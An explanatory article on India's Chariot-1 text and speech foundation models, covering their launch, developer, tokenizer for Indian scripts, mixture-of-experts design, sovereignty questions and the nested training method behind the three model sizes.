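# Chariot-1: India's foundation models for text and speech, their developer, design and languages

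## What was launched on 25 November 2026

Chariot-1 is a family of foundation models that work with text and speech in English and ten Indian languages. Foundation models are large artificial intelligence models trained on broad data so that people can adapt them to many tasks, such as answering questions or reading a web page aloud. Chariot Artificial Intelligence, a young Indian company, built Chariot-1 with support from the IndiaAI Mission, a programme through which the Indian government funds computing power, data and models built in India. The government set up the Mission in March 2024, according to Digital India's *AI models developed under IndiaAI Mission represent important progress*.

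S. Krishnan, Secretary of the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) and its most senior civil servant, launched the models in New Delhi on Wednesday 25 November 2026, at an event that included a showcase of Chariot's research. A report from the news agency ANI, which appears in Webindia123's *AI regulation papers in final stages, to be released shortly* (2026), includes his remarks from the launch and is time-stamped 9:11 pm that day. Several accounts, among them Free Press Journal's *India Unveils Home-Grown Chariot-1 AI Models* (2026), date the event to Thursday 26 November, which is the date of the ministry's written statement. IANS's *Govt launches indigenous Chariot-1 AI foundation models under IndiaAI Mission* (2026) covered the statement the same day.

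The ministry named two parts: the Chariot-1 Large Language Model, which generates text, and Chariot-1 TTS (text-to-speech), which generates spoken audio from written text. Chariot pre-trained both from scratch in India, a point the announcement emphasises and the next part of this section explains.

The ministry described "two models", but at the launch Parth Sarthi, a co-founder of the company, called Chariot-1 "one model, a backbone that powers all these different applications", according to the ANI report that Webindia123 carried. The two descriptions need not conflict, since two models can share an architecture (the arrangement of their parts) even if they have no trained numbers in common. Sarthi also counted automatic speech recognition (turning spoken audio into written text) among Chariot-1's abilities. Chariot had already announced a speech recogniser from the Chariot-1 family a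 month earlier. Odisha Diary's *Homegrown AI lab Chariot’s new speech model outperforms Google, ElevenLabs* (2026) reproduces a company release of 22 October about Chariot-1-ASR Realtime, which Chariot built on what it called the Chariot-1 foundation speech model.

| Feature | Reported fact | Origin |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Language model | 11 billion parameters, mixture of experts, three sizes | Official statement |
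| The three sizes | 10.7 billion, 1.7 billion and 745 million parameters | Press report |
| Active parameters | 4 billion per token | Press report |
| Speech languages (TTS) | English, plus Hindi, Bengali, Marathi, Tamil, Telugu, Kannada, Malayalam, Gujarati, Punjabi and Odia | Official statement |
| IndicShift, a shared alphabet for Indian scripts | Up to 2.5 times fewer tokens on Indian text than OpenAI's GPT tokenizer | Official statement |
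| Nested Training, three model sizes from one run | 62% faster than training the three separately | Official statement |
| Mixture of Vocabularies, which scores one part of the vocabulary at a time | 38% faster training | IndiaAI Mission, through ANI |

The official statement reached most readers through news agencies. IANS reported the IndicShift and Nested Training figures and the list of languages. *India presenta modelos soberanos de IA para textos y voz* (Rodríguez Delis, 2026), a dispatch for the Cuban agency Prensa Latina, gives the total of 11 billion parameters and the mixture-of-experts design. It closely follows the Indian government's account.

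The exact sizes and active parameter counts are less well sourced. They come from Faisal (2026), *India Unveils Chariot-1, Its First Homegrown Foundation Models for 11 Languages*, a short article on the technology site Paktechstan that gives no source for them. The largest size does at least round to the official 11 billion.

IANS reported that IndicShift uses "up to" 2.5 times fewer tokens than OpenAI's tokenizer, while ANI gave the figure as 2.5 times, without "up to" or any comparison. At best, then, a passage that takes 1,000 tokens with OpenAI's tokenizer takes 400 with IndicShift, and the saving will be smaller for some passages.

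News coverage of the launch also contained two errors. One is in Faisal's headline, which presents Chariot-1 as India's first home-built foundation models. IMPRI's *From Proposals to Products*, a review of the Mission's progress, lists four launches by February 2026: two language models from the company Sarvam AI, the Param2 model from a consortium around IIT Bombay, and Vachana, a set of voice models from the company Gnani.ai. On 4 November, three weeks before Chariot-1, IANS's *IndiaAI Mission releases 2 indigenous AI foundation models* (2026) reported another release under the Mission.

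The mistake probably arose because Chariot was among the first four teams the Mission selected, which does not mean it was the first to deliver. (The Mission went on to select twelve organisations, according to PIB, the government's press office.) Loose wording has helped the error persist. In *Can India shake off the label of being ‘shorted by AI’?*, Lan (2026) wrote of "the first of several initiatives" in a sentence that a reader could easily take to refer to Chariot-1.

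The other error is in India Blooms' *Move over global AI giants?* (2026), which says the models generate speech in 11 Indian languages. They generate speech in ten Indian languages and English.

### Parameters, pre-training, tokens and experts

A language model is a very large formula that takes in text and gives a probability for every piece of text that could follow. Parameters are the numbers in the formula that training adjusts. For example, a taxi fare of 15 rupees per kilometre plus a fixed 30 rupees is a formula with two parameters, 15 and 30. Anyone with a stack of old receipts could find both by trying values until the predicted fares matched the real ones. Chariot's largest model has 10.7 billion parameters.

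The number of parameters matters because a computer has to hold all of them in memory. At two bytes per parameter, a common way to store them, the three reported sizes would take up about 21, 3.4 and 1.5 gigabytes. The models come in three sizes to suit different devices. The largest would run poorly or not at all on an ordinary laptop, and the smallest would fit on a phone.

Pre-training is the long first stage in which the parameters get their values, which start out random. The training program feeds in a stretch of real text, say "The capital of Karnataka is", and the model assigns probabilities to what comes next. If "Bengaluru" got a low probability, the program shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have raised that probability. It repeats this over an enormous body of text. The "pre" refers to the shorter stages that developers usually add afterwards, for example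 to make the model follow instructions.

"From scratch" means that Chariot began with random numbers rather than another developer's finished model. Many developers start from an existing model, which is much cheaper and often sensible. *Building a State-of-the-Art Indic Tokenizer for Nemotron 3 Nano*, a technical article from Gnani.ai, describes how that company started with a model from the American chipmaker NVIDIA and extended it for Indian languages.

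A government might pay to pre-train a model from scratch partly to secure its supply. In June 2026 the US government directed the AI company Anthropic to block foreign nationals from its advanced models, according to an article on AI in India in Shaastra, a magazine published at IIT Madras. Lan reports that the episode raised doubts in India about Washington as a partner, and names a complete pipeline for pre-training from scratch as one of the three things that make Chariot-1 valuable.

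Secure supply alone is not quite enough reason to pre-train a model from scratch, since a company that has downloaded an open model such as NVIDIA's can also keep running it whatever the US government decides. Pre-training from scratch also gives the developer control over the design. A developer who starts from a finished model inherits decisions that are hard to reverse, and for Indian languages the hardest is how the model divides up text.

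That division produces tokens, the units of text a model processes. A token can be a word, part of a word or a single byte. A model might handle "unbelievable" as three tokens, "un", "believ" and "able". The tokenizer is the program that divides the text, using a fixed vocabulary that developers settle before pre-training begins. To build the vocabulary, they commonly start with single bytes, find the adjacent pair that occurs most often in a large sample of text, add the joined pair as a new entry, and repeat until the vocabulary reaches its planned size. In English, "t" and "h" soon become "th", and "th" and "e" become "the". Frequent strings end up with their own entries, while rare ones remain split into several tokens.

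The remaining two terms concern how much of the model is used for each token. An ordinary ("dense") model uses essentially all of its parameters to process every token. In a mixture of experts, some layers contain several parallel blocks, called experts, and a small component called a router picks a few of them for each token. For example, a model might have one billion parameters that it uses for every token, plus eight experts of one billion each, of which the router picks two. The model then has nine billion parameters in total but only three billion active parameters, which are the ones used to process a given token.

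According to Faisal's figures, Chariot's largest model uses 4 billion of its 10.7 billion parameters per token, or about 37%. By the usual rule of thumb of two arithmetic operations per active parameter, it needs about 8 billion operations per token, compared with about 21 billion for a dense model of the same total size. This saves computation but not memory, since all 10.7 billion parameters have to stay in memory in case the next token goes to different experts. The 4 billion figure can apply only to the largest model, because the other two each have fewer parameters than that in total.

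### Why Indian languages are a separate engineering problem

The ten Indian languages of Chariot's speech model use nine scripts. Hindi and Marathi share Devanagari, Punjabi uses Gurmukhi, and each of the others has its own script, according to Bharati Script, a project that offers one common script for Indian languages.

Many of these scripts have closely parallel letters for the same sounds, but computers store them as unrelated symbols. For example, the word *pustak* ("book") is written पुस्तक in Hindi and পুস্তক in Bengali. The two spellings match character for character but share no character codes. A model that starts with random parameters can learn the connection only from text in which the two words are used in similar ways. IndicShift is Chariot's attempt to build the connection in beforehand, by mapping 1,012 characters from 12 scripts to 350 letters.

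This would matter less if there were plenty of text, as there is for English. *Sarvam 1*, Sarvam AI's announcement of a two-billion-parameter model it released in 2024, lists a shortage of good training data as one of the two main obstacles for Indian languages. Separate scripts make the shortage worse because what a model learns from a Hindi sentence about books carries over less readily to Bengali.

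Translation models can fail completely on smaller languages. Chameli, a member of the Ho tribe and a community coordinator at an NGO in Chaibasa, told Shaastra about a study of people who forage for mushrooms called *gein* in Ho. No translation model could supply the Hindi word for them. Ho is also not one of Chariot's ten speech languages, which are all large and have far more written material.

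The other obstacle that Sarvam AI named is the tokenizer. When developers build a vocabulary by counting pairs in a sample that is mostly English, most of the entries go to English strings, and words in Indian scripts stay in fragments. The fragments are even smaller because UTF-8, the standard text encoding, uses one byte for a plain Latin letter and three for a Devanagari character. "Namaste" takes seven bytes in Latin letters, while नमस्ते has six characters and takes 18 bytes, so a tokenizer with no Devanagari entries would split the Devanagari word into 18 tokens.

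Real tokenizers do better than that, but Sarvam AI found that existing multilingual models often needed 4 to 8 tokens per word in Indian scripts, compared with 1.4 in English. At those rates, a 100-word paragraph would take 140 tokens in English and 400 to 800 in an Indian language.

The same content takes more tokens in an Indian language than in English. Providers commonly charge by the token, and a model generates its answer one token at a time, so the Indian-language user pays more and waits longer. Models also have a limit on how many tokens they can take in at once, and a long document in Tamil reaches it sooner than its English translation. Gnani.ai's *Building a State-of-the-Art Indic Tokenizer for Nemotron 3 Nano* makes the same point about cost from a company's perspective.

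Splitting words into more tokens also makes pre-training less efficient. A fixed amount of computing power can process a roughly fixed number of tokens, so the model trains on less text if every word takes five. This may partly explain why Chariot reported that IndicShift, in addition to saving tokens, improved performance on Indian languages by 5% to 8% with the same computing power. IANS took that figure from the ministry's statement.

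The size of the saving depends heavily on which tokenizer IndicShift is compared with. The official figure of 2.5 comes from a comparison with a general-purpose tokenizer from OpenAI. Tokenizers built for Indian languages had closed much of the gap with English well before Chariot-1. In 2024, Sarvam AI reported that its tokenizer used 1.4 to 2.1 tokens per word, and the lower end of that range is no worse than the figure for English.

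## Who built Chariot-1

Chariot Artificial Intelligence Pvt. Ltd. is a start-up in Noida, next to Delhi. Its co-founders, Parth Sarthi and Suvrat Bhooshan, both studied at Stanford, and Faisal reported that they founded the company in 2026. The ministry counts Chariot among the first four teams that the IndiaAI Mission selected, but the Mission chose those teams in April and May 2025, before the reported founding. News reports at the time named them as Sarvam AI, Soket AI, Gnani.ai and Gan AI. Bhooshan founded Gan AI, so Chariot probably took over its place, though company records suggest that this involved more than a change of name.

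### The founders

Chariot's October 2026 release, which Odisha Diary reproduced, describes the founders as former researchers from Google DeepMind and FAIR, Meta's research laboratory. It does not specify which founders worked at which laboratory.

Bhooshan told the media-technology magazine FEED (2023) that he had worked at Facebook AI Research (FAIR) in New York, publishing papers at academic conferences, and had left to start Gan AI in January 2021. If the release meant only these two people, Sarthi would be the one from DeepMind. This fits S. Krishnan's remarks at the launch, where he spoke of two graduates who had come back to India from leading AI laboratories, according to the ANI report in Webindia123.

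Sarthi's earlier research was probably on text. *RAPTOR* (2024), a Stanford paper on answering questions about long documents, has a Parth Sarthi as its lead author. The name and university match, but that doesn't prove he is the same person.

A language model can process only a limited amount of text at once, so a program that answers questions about a long report first has to find the relevant passages. The usual approach picks short passages that resemble the question, which works badly when the answer depends on the report as a whole. RAPTOR groups related passages and has a language model summarise each group. It then groups and summarises those summaries, repeating the process until it has a tree with the original text at the bottom and the broadest summaries at the top. The program answers questions by searching all levels of the tree together.

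In tests on three sets of documents, between 18.5% and 57% of the passages the program retrieved were summaries rather than original text. The program therefore used the upper levels, but these figures alone don't show that doing so improved the answers. Other researchers still compare their methods with RAPTOR. *Realize What Matters* (2026) did so and noted two limits: RAPTOR builds the same tree whatever the task, and its developers tested it on far smaller collections of text than the newer paper used.

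The speech expertise came from Bhooshan's company, Gan AI. In *Applying Foundational AI Models* (2023), an account by one of Gan AI's investors, Roychowdhary recalls that the company first tried to sell automatic dubbing for online videos. The technology was promising, but most voice studios were hard to sell to because it would have disrupted their workforce. Gan AI then turned to personalised video. In one campaign for the phone maker Vivo, it used a short clip of the cricketer Virat Kohli to produce videos in which he addressed customers by name and directed them to a particular salesperson at their nearest shop. That product depends on generating a convincing voice, so Gan AI had several years of practical experience with synthetic speech before the government selected it.

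### Is Chariot the same company as Gan AI?

If Gan AI had simply renamed itself, the company register should show it. Infyner's *Gan Studio Private Limited*, a profile compiled from register data, gives Gan Studio as Gan AI's legal name and lists the company as still active under that name in November 2026. Both this profile and InstaFinancials' *GAN STUDIO PRIVATE LIMITED*, which gives the company's status as of May 2026, list Dhiyo Vision as its only earlier name. Commercial copies of the register can lag behind the original, but NVIDIA was already using the name Chariot in February, and nine months would be a long lag for Infyner's profile.

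The two companies are even less likely to be unrelated, since they share a founder, a city and a line of work. Puri's *India Fuels Its AI Mission With NVIDIA*, published on NVIDIA's blog in February 2026, describes how Indian companies were using NVIDIA's software. Its list includes Sarvam AI, Soket AI, Gnani.ai and Chariot, but not Gan AI, which one would expect to find there. The list covers NVIDIA's users rather than the Mission's teams, so Gan AI's absence is only suggestive.

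The dates point the same way. If Faisal is right that Chariot dates from 2026, it was less than two months old when Puri wrote that it was developing a model with eight billion parameters. A team could get that far only if it had started the work somewhere else. (Faisal's date could also be wrong, or could refer to a public launch rather than a legal registration. Gan AI's own dates differ in this way: Bhooshan says he started it in 2021, but the legal entity dates from January 2018.)

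The best explanation is that Bhooshan and Sarthi set up Chariot as a new company and moved Gan AI's government-backed project into it. The ministry's phrase "first four teams" would then be accurate, since the team is older than the company. This is an inference from circumstantial evidence. It remains unclear whether Gan Studio owns part of Chariot and on what terms the Mission let the project move.

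Gan Studio's finances suggest a possible motive for setting up a separate company. Inc42's *Gan* puts the studio's revenue for the 2025 financial year at 16.5 crore rupees (165 million) and its total funding at $5.25 million. Infyner reports that revenue fell by 12.9% and profit by 79% the following year, and that the company's debts slightly exceeded its assets. Investors who wanted to fund research on foundation models might have preferred a new company to a share in a shrinking video-marketing business, but that is a guess.

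### How the plan changed

The government selected Gan AI to build a model that was much larger than anything Chariot has launched and had a narrower purpose. The May 2025 announcement described a multilingual text-to-speech model with 70 billion parameters, meant to achieve "superhuman" quality and surpass the world's leading systems.

By February 2026 the project had a new name and a much smaller model, which Puri describes as an eight-billion-parameter model for real-time text-to-speech. The model is probably smaller because it has to work in real time. It must produce each second of audio in less than a second, and the listener notices any delay before the first word. At two bytes per parameter, a 70-billion-parameter model takes up about 140 gigabytes, more than a single common data-centre chip can hold, while an eight-billion-parameter model takes up about 16. The smaller model is faster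 and far cheaper to run for a company that wants to answer thousands of phone calls at once.

The 2025 plan then grew into a family of models for text and speech. In October Chariot released its speech recogniser, which turns speech into text, the reverse of what Gan AI had promised. In November it released the text-to-speech model and a language model with 11 billion parameters. Sarthi now presented this breadth as the project's whole purpose, saying at the launch that one model was enough "to do 20 things", Webindia123 reports. Krishnan still called Chariot-1 "this text-to-speech model", which is closer to what the Mission had originally agreed to support.

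It is unclear whether the speech model that Krishnan launched is the one Puri described. Neither Webindia123 nor Faisal gives its size.

The cut from 70 billion parameters to 11 billion doesn't in itself show that Chariot fell short, because parameter count is a poor measure of a speech model. Listeners care whether the voice pronounces words correctly, sounds natural and responds quickly, and a larger model can be slower. It is fairer to judge Chariot by the 2025 announcement's promise to beat the world's best, and only comparisons of quality can show whether it did.

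### What the Mission gives a selected team

The main form of support is computing time. Training a large model requires many GPUs (graphics processing units, chips that do many calculations in parallel), and few Indian start-ups could afford them at market prices. The Mission has private data-centre companies supply the chips and pays part of the bill, up to 40% under its general scheme. At the launch, Sarthi said the Mission had been instrumental in getting Chariot its GPUs.

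The minister Ashwini Vaishnaw told Parliament that by July 2026 the Mission had chosen 20 proposals for foundation models, 12 large and 8 small. ANI's *IndiaAI Mission* (2026), which covered his answer, also reports that the Mission had approved 93.18 lakh GPU hours (about 9.3 million) for 237 projects of all kinds. A GPU hour is one chip working for an hour, so the total would keep 1,000 chips busy for a little over a year. The average is about 39,000 hours per project, but the report gives no separate figure for Chariot or Gan AI.

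Such an allocation might be roughly enough to train Chariot's largest language model once. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per active parameter for each token, so a model with 4 billion active parameters would need about 24 billion operations per token. Training it on two trillion tokens, a figure chosen only for illustration, would take about 33,000 GPU hours on chips that each manage 400 trillion operations per second in practice. That is slightly less than the average project's share. Experiments, failed runs and the speech models would require additional GPU hours.

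On the same assumptions, a dense model of 70 billion parameters would take about 583,000 GPU hours to train, or 6% of the total the Mission had sanctioned for all 237 projects. The comparison is rough because speech models train on different data, but the computing time needed may well have been another reason for the smaller design.

Selected teams can also benefit from the Mission's other programmes. Puri puts the Mission's total budget at over $1 billion and mentions a separate branch that helps AI start-ups raise money. He writes that Indian data centres will reserve capacity for companies that build models.

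The launch coverage in Webindia123 and Faisal's article leaves out who owns the finished parameters and whether the government may use them without paying. Chariot has made one component, IndicShift, open source, according to Free Press Journal. Any Indian developer, including Chariot's competitors, can build on an open component, whereas if a subsidised model stays private, the public benefits mainly through whatever services the company chooses to sell.

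### How "sovereign" is Chariot-1?

The ministry calls Chariot-1 a sovereign model. In its statement, as reported by IANS, the ministry associates the term with domestic research, training from scratch in India and a design that meets India's needs. Free Press Journal describes the purpose as reducing dependence on overseas technology.

Part of the government's case is that models like Chariot-1 prove India's ability to build them. The Pioneer's *India won’t be second to anybody in developing AI models* (2026) reports that when Krishnan launched a video model from another Mission-supported company in June 2026, he called it an answer to people who say that building models cannot succeed in India. He similarly said that Chariot-1 vindicated the Mission's faith in young Indian talent. Chariot-1's launch does show that a small Indian team can train a model of this size. It is weaker evidence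 that India "won't be second to anybody", since the leading American and Chinese developers train far larger models.

The other part is about who profits. Vivek Raghavan, a co-founder of Sarvam AI, argued in Business Today's *India’s ChatGPT obsession is no measure of AI success* (2026) that India now exports data and imports intelligence, much as it exported raw cotton and imported finished cloth in colonial times. Business Standard's *Foreign AI models can turn India into a digital colony* (2026) reported the same warning. Raghavan sells Indian models and gains if buyers agree with him, but his comparison is useful because it draws attention to who built the models India uses.

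Puri writes that Chariot was developing its eight-billion-parameter speech model with NeMo, NVIDIA's software for training models, which handles jobs such as dividing the work among many chips. Developers can use NeMo to train a model from scratch, as Sarvam AI did. NeMo is also open source, so a copy would stay usable if NVIDIA stopped cooperating, and the software therefore poses only a minor threat to sovereignty.

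The chips are a more serious concern. India's AI data centres run on tens of thousands of NVIDIA GPUs, according to Puri, and one provider, Yotta, has more than 20,000 of the recent Blackwell Ultra type. An Indian company, Netweb, manufactures some systems in India, but they use NVIDIA processors. If the United States cut off chip exports, Chariot could keep running its finished models for some years on the machines already in India. It would struggle to train much larger successors, and would fall further behind as the old chips wore out.

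Some developers use "sovereign" in another sense, for models that the buyer can run without an outside connection. Hindustan Times' *Two government-backed startups release sovereign AI models* (2026) applied the word to models from Soket AI and ZenteiQ that work offline. This may matter more to a defence laboratory or a hospital than where the model was trained, because no foreign company can read the data or switch the model off. But a downloaded American or Chinese model would also qualify, so this definition gives the government little reason to pay for training in India. Chariot's smaller models suit offline use if customers can get the parameters and not just an online service.

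Sceptics can also question whether India can afford to keep up. *India Pushes to Build Indigenous AI*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, cites a shortage of money and of written text in some Indian languages. It puts research and development spending at 3.5% of gross domestic product in the United States and 2.68% in China; India has long spent less than 1%. The Mission's supporters can reply that India's models need not match the largest ones to be worth selling. Bloomberg reported, in an article carried by ThePrint, that Sarvam AI and BharatGen hope to export their systems to developing countries that favour neither American nor Chinese ones. Those buyers would still depend on a foreign supplier, and most of the chips would still come from NVIDIA.

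## The language model: three sizes from one training run

A single training run, using a method Chariot calls Nested Training, produced the three sizes of language model that Faisal reported: 10.7 billion, 1.7 billion and 745 million parameters. A developer would want several sizes because customers run models in data centres, on laptops, on smartphones and on "edge devices" (small computers such as those inside cameras or kiosks), according to the ministry's statement, reported by IANS.

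### Which devices can hold each size

Memory is the first limit. A trained model still works fairly well when each parameter is stored in fewer than the usual 16 bits. At 4 bits, each parameter can take only 16 different values. The model then needs about a quarter of the memory and usually loses a little accuracy.

| Model | At 16 bits | At 4 bits, by arithmetic | At 4 bits, with typical overhead | Smallest suitable device |
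| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10.7 billion | 21.4 GB | 5.4 GB | 7.1 GB | Laptop with 16 GB of memory |
| 1.7 billion | 3.4 GB | 0.85 GB | 1.1 GB | Most recent phones |
| 745 million | 1.5 GB | 0.37 GB | 0.5 GB | Cheap phone or edge device |

Chariot's memory requirements are not public, so these figures are calculated from the reported model sizes. The overhead column relies on *Announcing Bonsai 27B* (2026) by PrismML, a company that compresses models. The announcement reports that a model with 27 billion parameters takes 54 GB at 16 bits and 18 GB in a good 4-bit version. At exactly 4 bits per parameter, it would take 13.5 GB. Real 4-bit versions are larger because developers keep some parts at higher precision and store extra numbers for converting the 4-bit values back to higher precision.

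PrismML's 3.9 GB model fits the memory budget of an iPhone 17 Pro, but PrismML recommends its 5.9 GB version for laptops. Chariot's largest model is therefore too big for a phone even at 4 bits, though an ordinary 16 GB laptop could hold it. The middle model would fit easily on that iPhone at 4 bits. At 16 bits it would barely fit, with little room for the text of a conversation.

The mixture of experts makes the largest model faster on a laptop. The laptop has to read every active parameter from memory to generate each token, and this usually limits its speed. At 4 bits, the model's 4 billion active parameters take up 2 GB. A laptop that reads 100 GB per second could produce at most 50 tokens per second, compared with about 19 for a dense model of 10.7 billion parameters.

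Even a very small mixture of experts can be worthwhile. *Training a 2.7B MoE from scratch for $200* describes a model built by a group of hobbyists, which has 2.7 billion parameters and uses 0.34 billion per token. On five of seven tests, it beat two dense models that were trained on the same number of tokens and used more parameters per token. It uses about 13% of its parameters for each token, while Chariot uses 37%, so Chariot's design saves much less computation relative to its size.

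Chariot's model sizes also leave a wide gap in the middle. Someone with an 8 GB laptop that is also running an operating system and a browser would probably have to use the 1.7-billion-parameter model, even though the laptop could hold a model two or three times as large. Some kinds of nesting can fill such gaps without extra training.

### How a small model can sit inside a large one

A language model is a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token by itself. The feed-forward part contains thousands of units called neurons. Each neuron calculates one number from the layer's input and uses it to make a contribution to the layer's output. Because these contributions are added together, a layer with half its neurons missing still produces an output of the right shape, but the quality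 is lower.

Devvrit, Kudugunta, Kusupati and colleagues (2023), in *MatFormer*, built a family of models on this property. They put the neurons of each layer in a fixed order and defined four sizes: the first eighth of the neurons, the first quarter, the first half, and all of them. With 8,000 neurons per layer, the four models would use the first 1,000, 2,000, 4,000 and 8,000. Each model therefore contains all the smaller ones, like a set of Russian matryoshka dolls, which gave the method its name. For an input *x*, the feed-forward part of size *i* calculates

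*T*ᵢ(*x*) = σ(*x* · *W*₁[0:*m*ᵢ]ᵀ) · *W*₂[0:*m*ᵢ]

Here *W*₁ and *W*₂ are tables of parameters with one row per neuron, and [0:*m*ᵢ] means the first *m*ᵢ rows. *W*₁ turns the input into one number per neuron, a simple function σ adjusts each number, and *W*₂ turns the adjusted numbers into the output. A developer can resize the model by changing only *m*ᵢ.

Cutting up an ordinary finished model in this way would work badly, because its most useful neurons could be anywhere in the order. Training has to bring them to the front. At each step of MatFormer training, the program picks one of the four sizes at random, runs some text through that size alone and adjusts the parameters it used. The first eighth of the neurons are trained at every step, while the last half are trained only when the program picks the largest size, about one step in four. The early neurons thus learn to work as a complete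 model, and the later ones to improve on it.

The program could instead train all the sizes jointly, running each one on the same text at every step. This takes a lot of computation because a smaller first layer produces a different output, which changes the second layer's input, so the program has to run each size from start to finish. Devvrit and colleagues argue that DynaBERT, an earlier nested model trained this way, got worse results because the same amount of computation allowed fewer adjustments to its parameters.

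Their largest language model had 850 million parameters and contained smaller models with as few as 582 million. The nested models predicted text better than separately trained models of the same sizes, and did better on tests where they saw a single example of the task. The researchers could also combine sizes, for example by using a quarter of the neurons in the early layers and half in the later ones. With four sizes to choose from in each layer, a 20-layer model contains about 1.1 trillion combinations. The combinations that worked best changed size little from layer to layer, and they were accurate although the researchers had not trained them directly. A Chariot model of this type could supply a version for the 8 GB laptop.

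Google brought the method to phones in 2025 with Gemma 3n. The E4B version contains a smaller one, E2B, which Google trained at the same time, and developers can use either or extract sizes in between. The labels stand for 4 billion and 2 billion "effective" parameters. The full counts are about 8 billion and 5 billion, but a device can keep many of those parameters outside its fastest memory.

Slicing only the feed-forward part is very unlikely to have produced Chariot's three sizes. MatFormer's smallest language model kept 68% of the parameters of its largest, because the attention part and the vocabulary tables stayed whole. Chariot's smallest model has only 7% as many parameters as its largest. Making it from the largest would also require other cuts, such as to attention parts, layers, experts or the number of values that represent each token.

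*Matryoshka Language Model Suites* (Godey and Artzi, 2026) covers a wider range of sizes by stacking models instead of slicing layers. The smallest model has 500 million parameters and 24 layers. Adding ten wider layers on top makes a model with 1.5 billion parameters, and adding five even wider layers makes one with 3 billion. At each join, the program rescales the smaller model's output, attaches a new representation of the same token to fill the extra width, and passes both to the wider layers. The larger models reuse the smaller ones' computation, so one pass through all 39 layers gives predictions from all three.

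Chariot's method could resemble either of these. The public accounts by IANS and Faisal describe the three sizes, the single training run and the gain in speed, but not whether the method slices or stacks, whether the sizes were trained jointly or in turn, or whether the small models are also mixtures of experts. That the models share parameters is a fairly safe inference from the name and the single run.

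The reported sizes would fit a stack quite well. Suppose the 1.7-billion-parameter model is dense and forms the lower part of the largest model. The upper part would then have 9 billion parameters. If all of those were in experts and the router picked two experts out of eight, each token would use a quarter of them, or 2.25 billion. The total would be 3.95 billion active parameters, close to the reported 4 billion. Many other designs would give the same total, so this is only an illustration.

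### Where a 62% gain could come from

IANS reported that the ministry cited a "62 per cent improvement in training speed". This most naturally means that the single run is 1.62 times as fast as three separate ones, so it takes 38% less time, not 62% less.

A rough calculation, which does not come from the Chariot-1 paper, supports the first reading. Training computation is roughly proportional to active parameters, so if each billion needs one unit per token, three separate runs need 4 + 1.7 + 0.745 = 6.445 units, compared with 4 for the largest model alone. The ratio is 1.61, so a single run would be 61% faster if the two smaller models added no computation. The one-point difference from 62% could easily be rounding, since 3.94 billion active parameters in the largest model would give 62%.

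For the time to fall by 62%, the single run would have to take about 2.45 units, far less than training the largest model alone. That could happen only if the largest model was left out of many training steps, as it is when MatFormer picks a model size at random for each step, and so received less training than it would have in a separate run.

The calculation assumes that all three models train on the same amount of text, that the smaller two use all their parameters for every token, and that the chips work equally efficiently on each model. The result is sensitive to these assumptions:

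| Assumption | Separate runs | Largest alone | Maximum gain in speed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Equal data, small models fully active | 6.445 | 4 | 61% |
| Small models would need only half the data | 5.22 | 4 | 31% |
| Small models also use only 37% of their parameters per token | 4.91 | 4 | 23% |
| Largest model runs at 80% of the others' efficiency | 7.445 | 5 | 49% |

The last case is realistic, because a mixture of experts often has to send tokens back and forth between chips that hold different experts. In that case, if the 62% gain was measured in time, it would be too large to explain even if the small models took no time to train. The figure makes most sense if it compares computation and the small models are dense.

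The size of the gain also helps identify the training method. If Chariot had sliced each layer and run all three sizes on every piece of text, it would have used the full 6.445 units per token and saved nothing. Training the sizes in turn, with an equal share of steps for each, would have used about 2.15 units per token and made the run three times as fast, but each size would have had less training. A stack gives a gain of about 61% without any adjustment, so it is the best guess for what Chariot did.

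Godey and Artzi's experiment is a good check because their model sizes are in similar proportions. Their separate models have 5.2 billion parameters in total and their nested one has 3.2 billion, so by the same arithmetic the separate runs should take 62.5% more computation. They took 57% more. Part of the difference is probably because each size needs its own output layer to score the vocabulary, and that work is not shared.

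Chariot's figure is therefore at the theoretical maximum, while the closest published experiment was a few points below it. The figure may come from parameter counts rather than measurement, or Chariot's other method, Mixture of Vocabularies, may have kept the computation for the extra output layers very low. Either explanation would make the figure a credible estimate of saved computation.

The saving would matter to a small company. Training the two smaller models separately would take another 20,000 GPU hours, on top of the 33,000 estimated earlier for training the largest model on two trillion tokens. Those 20,000 hours are about half of an average project's allocation from the IndiaAI Mission.

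### What nesting can cost in quality

Nested training is faster, but it might produce worse models. A small model trained separately can use whatever parameter values suit it best, while a nested model's parameters must also be a good starting point for the larger models, and these two aims can conflict.

Godey and Artzi measured the loss by training a nested set and a separate set on the same 35 billion tokens of educational web text. They also tested the separate models after 23 billion tokens, the point at which the two sets had used equal computation. The figures are average percentages of correct answers on seven multiple-choice tests:

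| Size | Separate, same text | Separate, same computation | Nested |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 500 million | 47.0 | 46.1 | 46.5 |
| 1.5 billion | 52.4 | 50.3 | 52.2 |
| 3 billion | 53.5 | 52.0 | 53.3 |

With the same text, nesting lowered scores by 0.2 to 0.5 points, with the largest drop in the smallest model. With the same computation, it raised scores at every size, by up to 1.9 points. The second comparison is more relevant to a developer with plenty of text and a fixed allocation of GPU hours. The first matters more for languages with little text, where a developer may run out of data before computing time. Differences of 0.2 points could be due to chance.

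The loss does not have to fall on the smallest model, because developers can give some sizes more weight than others when the program adds up their errors during training. In a smaller trial, Godey and Artzi found that changing this weighting closed much of the remaining gap and changed which size lagged behind. Chariot's developers could have used it to favour the phone model over the data-centre model, or the reverse.

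MatFormer's nested models did better still, beating separately trained ones, but their sizes were much closer together. Chariot's largest model has 14 times as many parameters as its smallest, compared with about 6 times in Godey and Artzi's set and 1.5 times in MatFormer's. Chariot's largest model is also a mixture of experts, unlike the models in either study. The two studies' results make a small loss plausible for Chariot but can't rule out a larger one.

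The direct test would be to train a separate 745-million-parameter model on Chariot's data and compare it with the nested one, language by language. Neither the ministry's statement nor Faisal reports such a comparison. The smallest model deserves the most attention because it has to fit English, code and many Indian languages into the fewest parameters.

### How nesting compares with distillation and pruning

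Developers already had two common ways to make a small model from a large one. One is distillation, in which the small model learns from the large model's predictions as well as from the text. After "The capital of Karnataka is", the text supplies one answer, "Bengaluru". The large model might give "Bengaluru" 90%, the older name "Bangalore" 8% and "Mysuru" 1%, from which the small model can also learn that the first two are nearly interchangeable. The small model learns more from each sentence, but developers have to run the large model over all the text or store its predictions.

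Running a model on a text takes about a third of the computation of training it on that text. If Chariot had trained its largest model first and used it to distil the other two on the same text, the total would have been about 4 + 1.33 + 2.445 = 7.8 units, more than three separate runs. Distillation can still be worth it if the small models end up better or need less text.

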